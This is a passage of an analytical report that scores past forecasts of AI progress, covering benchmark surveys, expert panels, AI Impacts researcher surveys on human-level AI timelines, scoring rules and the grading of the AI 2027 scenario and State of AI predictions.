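| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain as a share of actual gain |
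|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The median forecast was closer to the outcome than a no-change forecast on all five scores. This doesn't contradict the Persuasion Tournament results, because the survey covered five scores that were rising quickly, while the tournament covered many quantities that hardly changed. It is less clear whether the forecasters would have beaten a trend rule, since several of them said they had simply extended a trend.

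The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. A few dozen people explained their forecasts, and two mistakes stand out. Some called the test hard without looking at how fast scores had been rising. Others wrongly thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would draw attention to their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. This second mistake was about what companies would report rather than what models could do.

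Forecasters made the opposite error on SWE-bench Verified, where they missed by only 7 points but predicted almost twice the actual gain. They argued that companies were competing hard on the test and that scores usually rise quickly in the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores hadn't come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty problems were responsible, because it put the error rate at 5% to 10% and the many models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems. OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more plausible, because it found enough faulty tests to limit a correct system to about 84%. If faulty tests did hold scores down, the forecasters may have reasoned about the models better than their accuracy suggests.

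A forecast for FrontierMath shows how an itemised estimate can fail. An analyst writing for Epoch had expected a score clearly above 50%. He reasoned that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate problems might score near 75%. But difficulty for people was a poor guide to which problems a model could solve, partly because models could sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. He also thought he had read too much into o3's jump from 2% to about 25%. Other participants did the same, but to a lesser extent. The median forecast was about 30% too low before o3 and about 10% too high afterwards.

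Some participants also gave 80% intervals.

| Question | Intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue of AI companies | 57.7% |

The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, almost exactly what it should be. But everyone forecast the same five results, so this is much weaker evidence of calibration than hundreds of separate questions would be.

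The largest miss was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. A better figure for the end of 2024 was $6.4 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating growth. Many participants multiplied the starting value by two or three, which would give at most $19.2 billion even from the better figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold from that figure.

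Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, no better than saying 50% each time. On weapons, many participants correctly doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat. But a model could also meet OpenAI's threshold by giving enough help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 appears to have done so in 2025. Epoch AI adds that another 2025 study found superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimating how much help models could give.

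The survey participants' good benchmark forecasts don't support their views about the more distant future. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that a naive reading of these forecasts puts the world on track for human-level AI in 2030, the participants' median date. However, participants who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, and the difference was well within chance. The Persuasion Tournament likewise found almost no relationship between short-range accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

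### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed group of people for new forecasts every month. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, and will run until 2028. Because the same people keep answering, researchers will be able to see who changes their mind and whether they do so in time.

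Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later, but the majority of experts already appear to have been wrong on some of them. In the first waves, only 23% of the experts predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Epoch AI declared the hardest tier saturated in September 2026, a little over a year after the panel began. The experts may have had a different standard of saturation in mind, but the view that it would take until the 2030s is now hard to defend.

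The panel also forecast scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median forecasts were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best score to reach at least 60% by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026). The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the superforecasters who gave the highest forecasts deserve more weight on similar questions, though that should depend on their accuracy over several results.

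*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that in June 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon in the same wave as general AI. A question on the 80% horizon should be easier to score than one on the 50% horizon. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had that spring. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was about 11 times its 80% horizon. At the same ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, well within the range that METR's tasks covered.

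### Differences between the designs

| Forecasts | Who took part | Reward | When they forecast | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind contest | 60 to 70 forecasters | $5,000 per benchmark | August and September 2021 | the platform's crowd forecast |
| Steinhardt's list | one research group | reputation | July 2022 | his own judgement, moved towards Metaculus |
| Persuasion Tournament | 80 superforecasters, 89 experts | prizes for accuracy and persuasion | June to October 2022 | median |
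| AI Digest survey | 421 volunteers | public ranking | before and after o3 | median |
| Expert panel | experts, superforecasters and the public | a long-term record of accuracy | monthly since June 2025 | median of each group |

These differences make it hard to say which kind of forecaster is best. The AI Digest participants chose to take part, and people who expect fast progress will look skilled in a fast year. They might have done badly in a slow year like the one Hypermind's forecasters expected in 2021. Forecasters don't always underestimate progress, since an earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI predictions found weak evidence that its crowd had expected more than occurred.

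Profession seems to matter little. The expert panel's organisers compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

A formal question may improve an expert's forecast even if the reward is small. In 2022 Steinhardt thought experts were worse than professional forecasters, but he was judging the experts by hallway conversations. A year later, the experts who had submitted numerical forecasts to the Persuasion Tournament looked better than the superforecasters. He attributed the difference partly to effort and partly to which experts chose to take part.

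The date of a forecast can matter more than either, but only if forecasters use the information available by then. In 2022, Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt and could read his published reasoning, yet their MMLU forecast was much worse. The AI Futures Project reports that 138 people answered the AI Digest survey before o3's announcement and 275 answered after it. It ranked the two groups separately as well as together. Ranking them only together would partly reward people for answering late.

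Discussion can make a combined forecast less accurate. At least one participant in the Persuasion Tournament cited Steinhardt's report on the 2021 contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. That was good advice, but if everyone reads the same warning, their errors become more alike and taking the median cancels out less of the error. Organisers can get the benefits of both discussion and independent forecasts by collecting a forecast from each person before the discussion and another afterwards, as the tournament did.

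A public forecast for the next few months can miss a result that already exists if the people who know it keep it secret. In a comment on *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a participant in both the Hypermind contest and the Persuasion Tournament wrote that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result months before the public. Other readers disagreed about whether insiders should use such knowledge to improve a forecast or must keep it secret.

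More resolved questions would help separate skill from a lucky year. Sarma and colleagues recommend frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. A larger set of questions already exists. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023.

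## Using surveys of researchers about distant milestones

Many forecasts of human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers. These forecasts often extend decades ahead, while tournament questions rarely go beyond about six years. Nobody can check the main survey answers yet, so the evidence about their reliability comes from old predictions whose dates have passed and from easier questions in the same surveys.

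### The older record

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had collected from the literature since the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong and Sotala assigned each of the 95 a single "median AI" date and compared them. Experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two common jokes about the field, and found that predictors did not tend to expect AI just before their own deaths but did favour dates 15 to 25 years ahead.

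The mathematician I. J. Good is a clear example, from quotations that Muehlhauser (2016) collected in a review for Open Philanthropy. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he named 1978, which was 16 years away, and in 1970 he named 1994, which was 24 years away, give or take ten years.

A forecaster can consistently say, year after year, that a milestone is 20 years away. If she thinks each year brings a 3.4% chance of success, the date by which she gives success a 50% chance stays 20 years ahead until it happens. Fifty years of failure would have an 18% chance if she were right, so it is only mild evidence against her. A 2012 forecast of "15 to 25 years" meant 2027 to 2037, and Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and compute-based models now centre on the 2030s.

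The people who published dates may not have been typical either. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one such collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. If Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions came from a similar mix of people, they are weak evidence of what most researchers thought.

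Muehlhauser also read many early predictions in context to see whether the field's founders were as overconfident as people say, and found that some were. Marvin Minsky, for example, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. But Minsky denied the most extreme quotation, in which he predicted a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. The *Life* magazine article that quoted him also got basic facts wrong. It called Alan Turing "Ronald" and said that Shakey, a robot that could barely manage straight corridors, could travel about the moon for months.

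Herbert Simon's forecast is harder to judge. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines do better, if the machines' lead is even larger in other jobs. Simon's expectation is therefore consistent with his claim that machines could do any human work.

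A 1972 survey is better evidence of what researchers expected than famous quotations are. Of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected AI at adult human level within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. The majority therefore expected it by 2022, which was too early by most definitions, but the 42% who expected a longer wait were right. Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question between then and 2005.

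### Who answers

Katja Grace has led the largest series of surveys, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. They invite people who have published at leading AI conferences and journals, covering two of these venues at first and six since 2023. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can contact, pays respondents, sends reminders and hides the topic in the invitation, so that people with strong views on it are not especially likely to reply. Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, whose wording has hardly changed between rounds.

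Most of the people invited still don't answer. The response rate was 15% in 2023. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of those replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

A low response rate biases the results only if people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023 AI Impacts looked up demographic details of people who hadn't replied and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but people with the same background can still disagree about AI. The sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. Those researchers see new models before anyone else, so underrepresenting them may make the median date later.

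### Scoring the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance? (2017)* describes the 2016 round, in which researchers also answered questions about 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a hit song. For each task, they gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

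In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, an analyst scored the median answers. He allowed a year for a laboratory to do the work, so he used the chances the researchers gave of each task being achieved within five and a half years. He judged that 10 of the tasks had been achieved, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15.

| Chance the researchers gave | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
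| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The analyst rounded each chance down to the nearest one the researchers had stated, or up to 10% if it was lower, which put 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. The six achieved tasks at 10% contribute 6 × 0.81, or 4.86, and the other 26 tasks contribute 1.94, for a total of 6.80, or 0.21 per task. He thought the rounding was unfair to the researchers, but drawing straight lines between their stated points gives 0.22, so the rounding made little difference.

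A forecast of 31% for every task would also have scored 0.21. The 31% could be known only in hindsight, but the comparison shows that the researchers were better at judging how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones. They still had some skill at judging which ones, since randomly shuffling their 32 forecasts among the tasks would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average.

The result also depends on disputed judgements about which milestones had been reached. DeepMind's StarCraft program beat 99.8% of human players but not the best. Language models could write a sorting program in Python, but they had seen such programs in training, and the question described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples. The analyst first counted StarCraft as achieved and explaining a game as not achieved, then reversed both, which worsened the researchers' score from 0.19 to 0.21.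 Counting high-school essays as achieved, which he considered reasonable after Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, would worsen it to 0.24. One more change like that would make the score worse than if the researchers had answered 50% to every question.

Overall, the researchers' forecasts weren't clearly too early or too late. They expected about nine achievements and got ten. When the analyst moved all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.29. But their errors balanced out because progress was faster than they expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics. Lack of interest may explain some of the slower progress. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating people at Angry Birds within six years, but apparently no leading laboratory seriously tried.

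A later scoring might look less balanced. The researchers put the even-chance date for winning the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, 35 years away, in 2051. After the Olympiad gold of 2025 and the recent scores on FrontierMath, that looks far too late. Fifteen of the 32 tasks had an even-chance date in 2026, so a scoring now would be a much better test than the first, when only eight tasks had reached theirs. A reader of the analysis pointed out that respondents in the 2022 round also put several tasks about five years away that ChatGPT could do within months.

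### Every task or every job

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. *High-level machine intelligence* exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labour* is possible when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people.

The survey also asks about timing in two ways. Half the respondents get fixed probabilities and give the year when each is reached, while the other half get fixed years and give the probability for each. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023.

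| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Respondents asked to name a year put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 20 years away, while those asked to name a probability gave 50% only for 40 years. The two groups were random halves of the same sample, so the wording must account for nearly all of the difference. The 2016 round had a similar gap. Respondents to one version put a 50% chance 40 years away, while respondents to the other gave a 30% chance within 40 years.

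The gap between tasks and occupations is larger and harder to defend. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but the median is 50 years later. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires economic deployment. That would explain a delay, but the question is only whether machines "could be built". Some respondents may have considered deployment anyway. Some may also have taken "task" to mean a short, separate exercise and "occupation" to mean something like a surgeon's whole working life. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap isn't clear.

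The same opinions among researchers can therefore give a planner three different probabilities that machines will be able to do everything by 2033. The table lists 0% and 10%, and drawing a line between the 5-year and 20-year answers in the "every task" column gives about 23%.

### Combining the answers

Each respondent gives only three points, so AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth probability curve, to each person's answers. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%.

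The gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but not always through three. For example, one respondent gave a 90% probability for 150 years ahead, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski found that more flexible curves hardly change the combined result, because such errors largely cancel out.

The choice of average matters more. Averaging years doesn't work, because a few people give enormous numbers. When asked how long it would take to reach an even chance that every occupation could be automated, people gave a mean answer of 784,000 years and a median of 70. Averaging probabilities avoids this problem but gives a few people with high answers a lot of influence. Suppose five people give 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some year. The mean is about 32% and the median is 5%. The answers about occupations look similar for 2040 and 2060, with most people near zero and a few very high.

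Adamczewski used medians and merged the task and occupation answers, which gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean, and moderate confidence in merging the answers. Merging them stops people from picking whichever question suits their argument, and he found that people had reported the earlier date, from the task question, far more often. But 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that contradict each other, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the date researchers believe in.

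His figures for how much researchers disagreed are more useful. The middle half of researchers put the probability of full automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

### How the dates have moved

The table gives the headline dates and number of respondents for each round. The respondent counts come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts published the results of the latest round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers.

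| Round | Respondents | 50% for every task | Years ahead | 50% for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task barely moved in the six years to 2022. (Some accounts give 2060 for the 2022 round.) It then moved 12 years earlier in the next round, after the release of ChatGPT, and another five years earlier in the round after that. The 2023 survey drew researchers from more conferences and journals, which may explain part of the 12-year shift but not the five-year one. The forecast dates for automating occupations also moved earlier in both rounds.

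This trend is only a weak reason to expect an even earlier date next time. If researchers could foresee that new evidence would bring their date forward, they should have brought it forward already. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence that they react too slowly, because that would happen a quarter of the time by chance. The published date of 2042 is old, though, since it reflects what researchers thought before the Olympiad gold and before nearly all the time-horizon results of 2025 and 2026.

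Comparing different surveys can hide such changes. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll, first reported in 2014, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Comparing that with the December 2024 forecast of 2042 would suggest that opinion had hardly moved in ten years, but AI Impacts' own series shows a shift of almost two decades.

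### Other current dates

Forecasts from 2026 differ at least as much in what they measure as in their dates.

| Source | Date of an even chance | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 | machines do every task better and more cheaply |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
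| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | the same |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | August 2028 | one system passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test and an Atari game |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | October 2032 | one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing that general AI exists before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. An expert who holds both median views gives general AI a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance by 2050, so her unconditional even-chance date is later than 2050. The gap between the institute's forecast and AI Impacts' 2042 is therefore larger than it looks, even though the institute's definition leaves out physical work and should be easier to meet in that respect.

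The panel also answers some questions about what its own members will say. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported one such answer as the probability of a rapid-progress scenario, and the institute corrected it after a reader's criticism. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched events. An expert could predict that share while thinking the scenario only 5% likely, if she expected a minority of panelists to choose it whatever happened.

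The panel's answers about METR's 80% time horizon help check its longer-range forecasts. In April 2026 the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027. But the median expert thought it would take until 2030 to have an even chance of reaching eight hours, and the median superforecaster thought it would take until 2028. The medians for the two questions may come from different people, and some may have expected progress to slow. Still, someone who uses the 2030 date should ask what would cause the slowdown, because the experts' short-range forecast doesn't show one.

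A looser definition can bring the forecast date to the present. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined general AI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. With so few respondents, each figure could easily be off by eight or ten points, but sampling error could not plausibly move the median forecast to the 2040s.

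### Uses of a long-range survey

The 2016 tasks are the closest thing to a track record for predicted dates of human-level AI, and they support only modest confidence over about six years. They don't justify planning around 2042 rather than 2035 or 2060.

A survey is better evidence about researchers' opinions than about AI. It can refute the claim that experts agree human-level AI is imminent, or the claim that no serious researcher expects it soon. Repeated surveys that keep the same wording can also show when opinion changes, as it did between 2022 and 2023.

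A survey can inform a decision if the answers to every version of its question support the same choice. Suppose a government would start a cheap preparation if the chance of reaching a milestone within 20 years were above 1%. The 2023 medians for that period run from 2% to 50%, so they all support starting, though the lowest only narrowly. If an expensive measure is worthwhile only above 25%, the decision depends on which version of the question the government relies on, and it needs other evidence, such as compute trends and the short-range forecasts.

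Survey questions about near-term milestones deserve more attention than they get, because their outcomes will show whether researchers tend to predict milestones too early or too late. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance to each of several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, producing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. If AI can do nearly all such tasks well before 2028, a forecaster should also expect the more distant milestones sooner, but should shift those dates by less, because respondents to the 2016 survey predicted text milestones too late and robotics milestones too early.

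## Scoring a forecast and finding why it missed

Scoring starts when a forecaster makes the forecast and decides what will count as success. If she waits until she knows the result, she will be tempted to choose the rule that makes her look best.

1. Write down the resolution rule: the version of the test, the set-up, the closing date and who decides unclear cases.
2. Write down what a simple rule predicts, such as no change or a continued trend.
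3. When the date has passed, score both forecasts.
4. Check the measure. Look for faulty items, a changed test or a different set-up.
5. Put the actual inputs into the original calculation. If the answer is now right, the error was in the inputs.
6. If it is still wrong, find out how the systems got their results. If they used a new process, the error was in the mechanism. If they used the expected one, it was in the curve.

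Suppose the current score is 60, and a forecaster expects compute to grow tenfold in a year and each tenfold increase to add 8 points. She forecasts 68, but the result is 64. If compute grew only threefold, her curve gives 60 + 8 × log10(3), or about 63.8, so the error was in her compute forecast rather than her curve. If compute did grow tenfold and the systems worked as she expected, she should fit a new curve.

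Coulom's 2014 forecast that programs would need another decade or more to beat top Go players missed because the mechanism changed. Programs went from relying on random games alone to combining neural networks with search. Forecasts of 2022 scores on MATH missed largely because the inputs changed. Forecasters had extended scores from a time when hardly anyone had worked on the test, and Google then trained a large model on a great deal of mathematical text.

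Correct forecasts need the same check, because two errors can cancel out. This happened when Hsu got the right date for Go using the wrong method.

### Two scores for one event

The *logarithmic score*, an alternative to the Brier score, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, as with the Brier score. A language model's loss on a single word has the same formula.

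Superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold that it won in July 2025, and experts gave it an 8.6% chance. The last column adds a hypothetical forecaster who was almost certain that no AI would win it.

| | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.8 | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| Brier score if there had been no gold | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
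| Logarithmic score if there had been no gold | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.001 |

The logarithmic score separates the forecasters better. The superforecasters' penalty is 54% higher than the experts' on that score, but only 14% higher on the Brier score. The superforecasters gave gold a 2.3% chance, which puts their Brier score close to the maximum of 1, so a forecast of 0.1% would have scored almost the same. The logarithmic score has no maximum, so it still separates such forecasts. But a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty, so a single forecast can decide a whole contest.

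The two groups' scores differ by 1.3, so their probabilities differ by a factor of e^1.3, or about 3.7. Someone who had trusted the superforecasters four times as much as the experts would now trust them about equally. That is a fair-sized change but easy to reverse, because each similar event that fails to happen narrows the gap by 0.067, and about twenty of them would close it.

### The pace of AI 2027

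The scenario AI 2027 tells one detailed story and doesn't give a probability for each event, so neither score applies to it. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, instead compared the pace of real events with the pace of the story. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave each measurable prediction a multiplier, which was 1 if reality was keeping up with the story and 0.5 if it was moving half as fast.

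OpenAI's valuation shows roughly how this works. The story starts in April 2025, when OpenAI was worth $300 billion, and valuations reach $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October. Growth that took two months in the story took about six in reality, so the actual pace was about a third of the predicted one. The authors' figure for valuation was 44%, so they must have calculated it somewhat differently.

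They graded 15 predictions this way, up to the end of 2025. Averaging within categories and then across them gave 58% to 66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which had mostly grown on schedule. They averaged by category to keep compute from dominating the score, because they were more certain about how much compute companies would have than about what it would achieve. That is a sensible reason, but the choice lowered the headline figure by at least 10 points.

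A pace can be converted into dates. In the story, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the start. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expected compute and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the period to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some of the individual results were sensitive to the choice of measure.

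| Prediction | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon, against the forecasting model's central path | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph the authors published | 1.00 | 0.66 |

The published graph contained an error, so the same horizon was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on which version of the forecast it was compared with. One reason to score the published version is that readers saw it in 2025, but the corrected path better shows whether the model works.

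AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified and missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. The benchmark's faulty tests may have capped scores just below 85%, but they can't explain much of the miss, because the best score was only 74.5%.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, judged the same forecast much more favorably, calling it "remarkably close" because Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. It also put Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August, while the AI Futures Project used 74.5%. The higher figure presumably comes from a set-up that allowed more computation per problem. A resolution rule that specified the set-up would have prevented the disagreement.

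The worst result was for *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of improving AI software. Its pace was only 17%. The blog Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift itself was 17% of the forecast, but two of the scenario's authors replied that they had mainly been wrong about the starting level. One author told readers of the AI Futures Project that METR's trial of AI coding tools hadn't come out when they made their estimate. An invented example shows how a wrong starting level could produce such a low score. A forecaster thinks uplift is 1.30 and expects it to reach 1.60 in a year, but it actually rises from 1.05 to 1.35. The rise is as large as she expected, but measured from her starting point, uplift has covered only 0.05 of the expected 0.30, or 17%. The error still delays the scenario, because a curve that starts lower reaches any given level later.

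In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of its pace. The set of predictions had changed since the first grading, so this doesn't show that progress sped up. The team had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts, including the SWE-bench miss, and the late-2025 compute forecasts. They left out the Chinese compute budget for lack of data. Their largest error was now in how much the public would care about AI, though they suspected they had chosen a poor survey question to measure it.

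Neither percentage includes the qualitative predictions, which the authors graded separately. They found most of those for 2025 on pace, but some were easy to get right. One described how companies train models to follow a written specification, which they already did when the scenario came out. The authors had expected the leading company to be 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was 0 to 2 months. In a chapter about mid-2026, China merges its AI projects and gives them top priority, which apparently hasn't happened.

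Progress slower than the AI 2027 scenario also isn't quite the same as a bad forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, said the team had made the scenario as plausible as they could at that level of detail, and that its overall timing was close to the lead author's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that codes better than people was 2030, two years later than their forecasting model's output, because he allowed for mistakes nobody had found yet. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the model's date.

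### Predictions for the coming year

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions in each edition and grades them in the next. Of the 69 it has graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions. Half credit makes the most difference for the latest ten, of which two were hits and five were partly right. It raises their score from 20% to 45%.

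The forecasters didn't attach probabilities to their predictions, so we can't tell whether 48% is good. They were well calibrated if they gave each prediction an even chance, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure. They argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions were about unusual events. That seems right, because someone who said "no" to all 69 would have been correct 36 times on the strict count, only three more than the forecasters. If they had picked unusual events at random, "no" should have done far better. How much better depends on how often such events happen, which is hard to estimate for something like the collapse of a particular merger.

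The forecasts that missed often got the direction right but the date too early. In 2018 the authors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year, but this didn't happen until 2022. If they had given a separate probability for each of several years, they would have received some credit for this prediction and still been penalised for the wrong date. They also sometimes identified a trend correctly but picked the wrong company.

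*Hurtling through 2026* grades predictions that did have probabilities. In January, its author, Ajeya Cotra, named five tasks that she thought AI systems had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones to which she gave about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives their status as of 13 August.

| Subject | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
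|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a typical ten-year-old | done | Slay the Spire 2, near a top player's level | not done |
| Logistics | a child's birthday party | unclear | a wedding with 100 guests | far off |
| Video | a coherent 4-minute story | close | a 10-minute film of festival standard | not done |
| Game design | a basic visual novel | probably done | a first-rate text game | not done |
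| Mathematics | the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | done | a paper for a top journal | disputed |

Cotra calls a prediction "falsified" once AI has done the task, even if she had given AI an 80% chance of doing it. AI's successes at Pokémon and the Olympiad problem therefore count in her favour, though both came sooner than her forecasts required.

The mathematics paper is the hardest to judge. AI systems had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. But the original prediction was for a paper, and several people told her that AI couldn't explain such results well enough to write one alone. She had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, so she considers the task done in spirit.

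That one ruling could more than double her final Brier score. If AI manages the remaining tasks she put at 80% by December and none of the others she put at 20%, her score will be 0.10 if the paper counts and 0.04 if it doesn't. A calibrated forecaster would expect 0.16 with these probabilities. Even getting all ten right wouldn't be strong evidence that she was too cautious, because a calibrated forecaster would do that 11% of the time.

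She judged that AI was reaching the tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. But she didn't raise her probabilities for extreme milestones, such as fully automated AI research, by as much. Tasks that are easy to specify also tend to be easier for AI, so success on them is weaker evidence about other tasks. Epoch AI makes a related point about benchmark forecasts. If someone expects human-level AI late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, fast-rising scores give them little reason to change that date.

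According to Planned Obsolescence, she overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark in 2025 and, like the other survey participants, greatly underestimated AI revenue.

### Effects that came later than predicted

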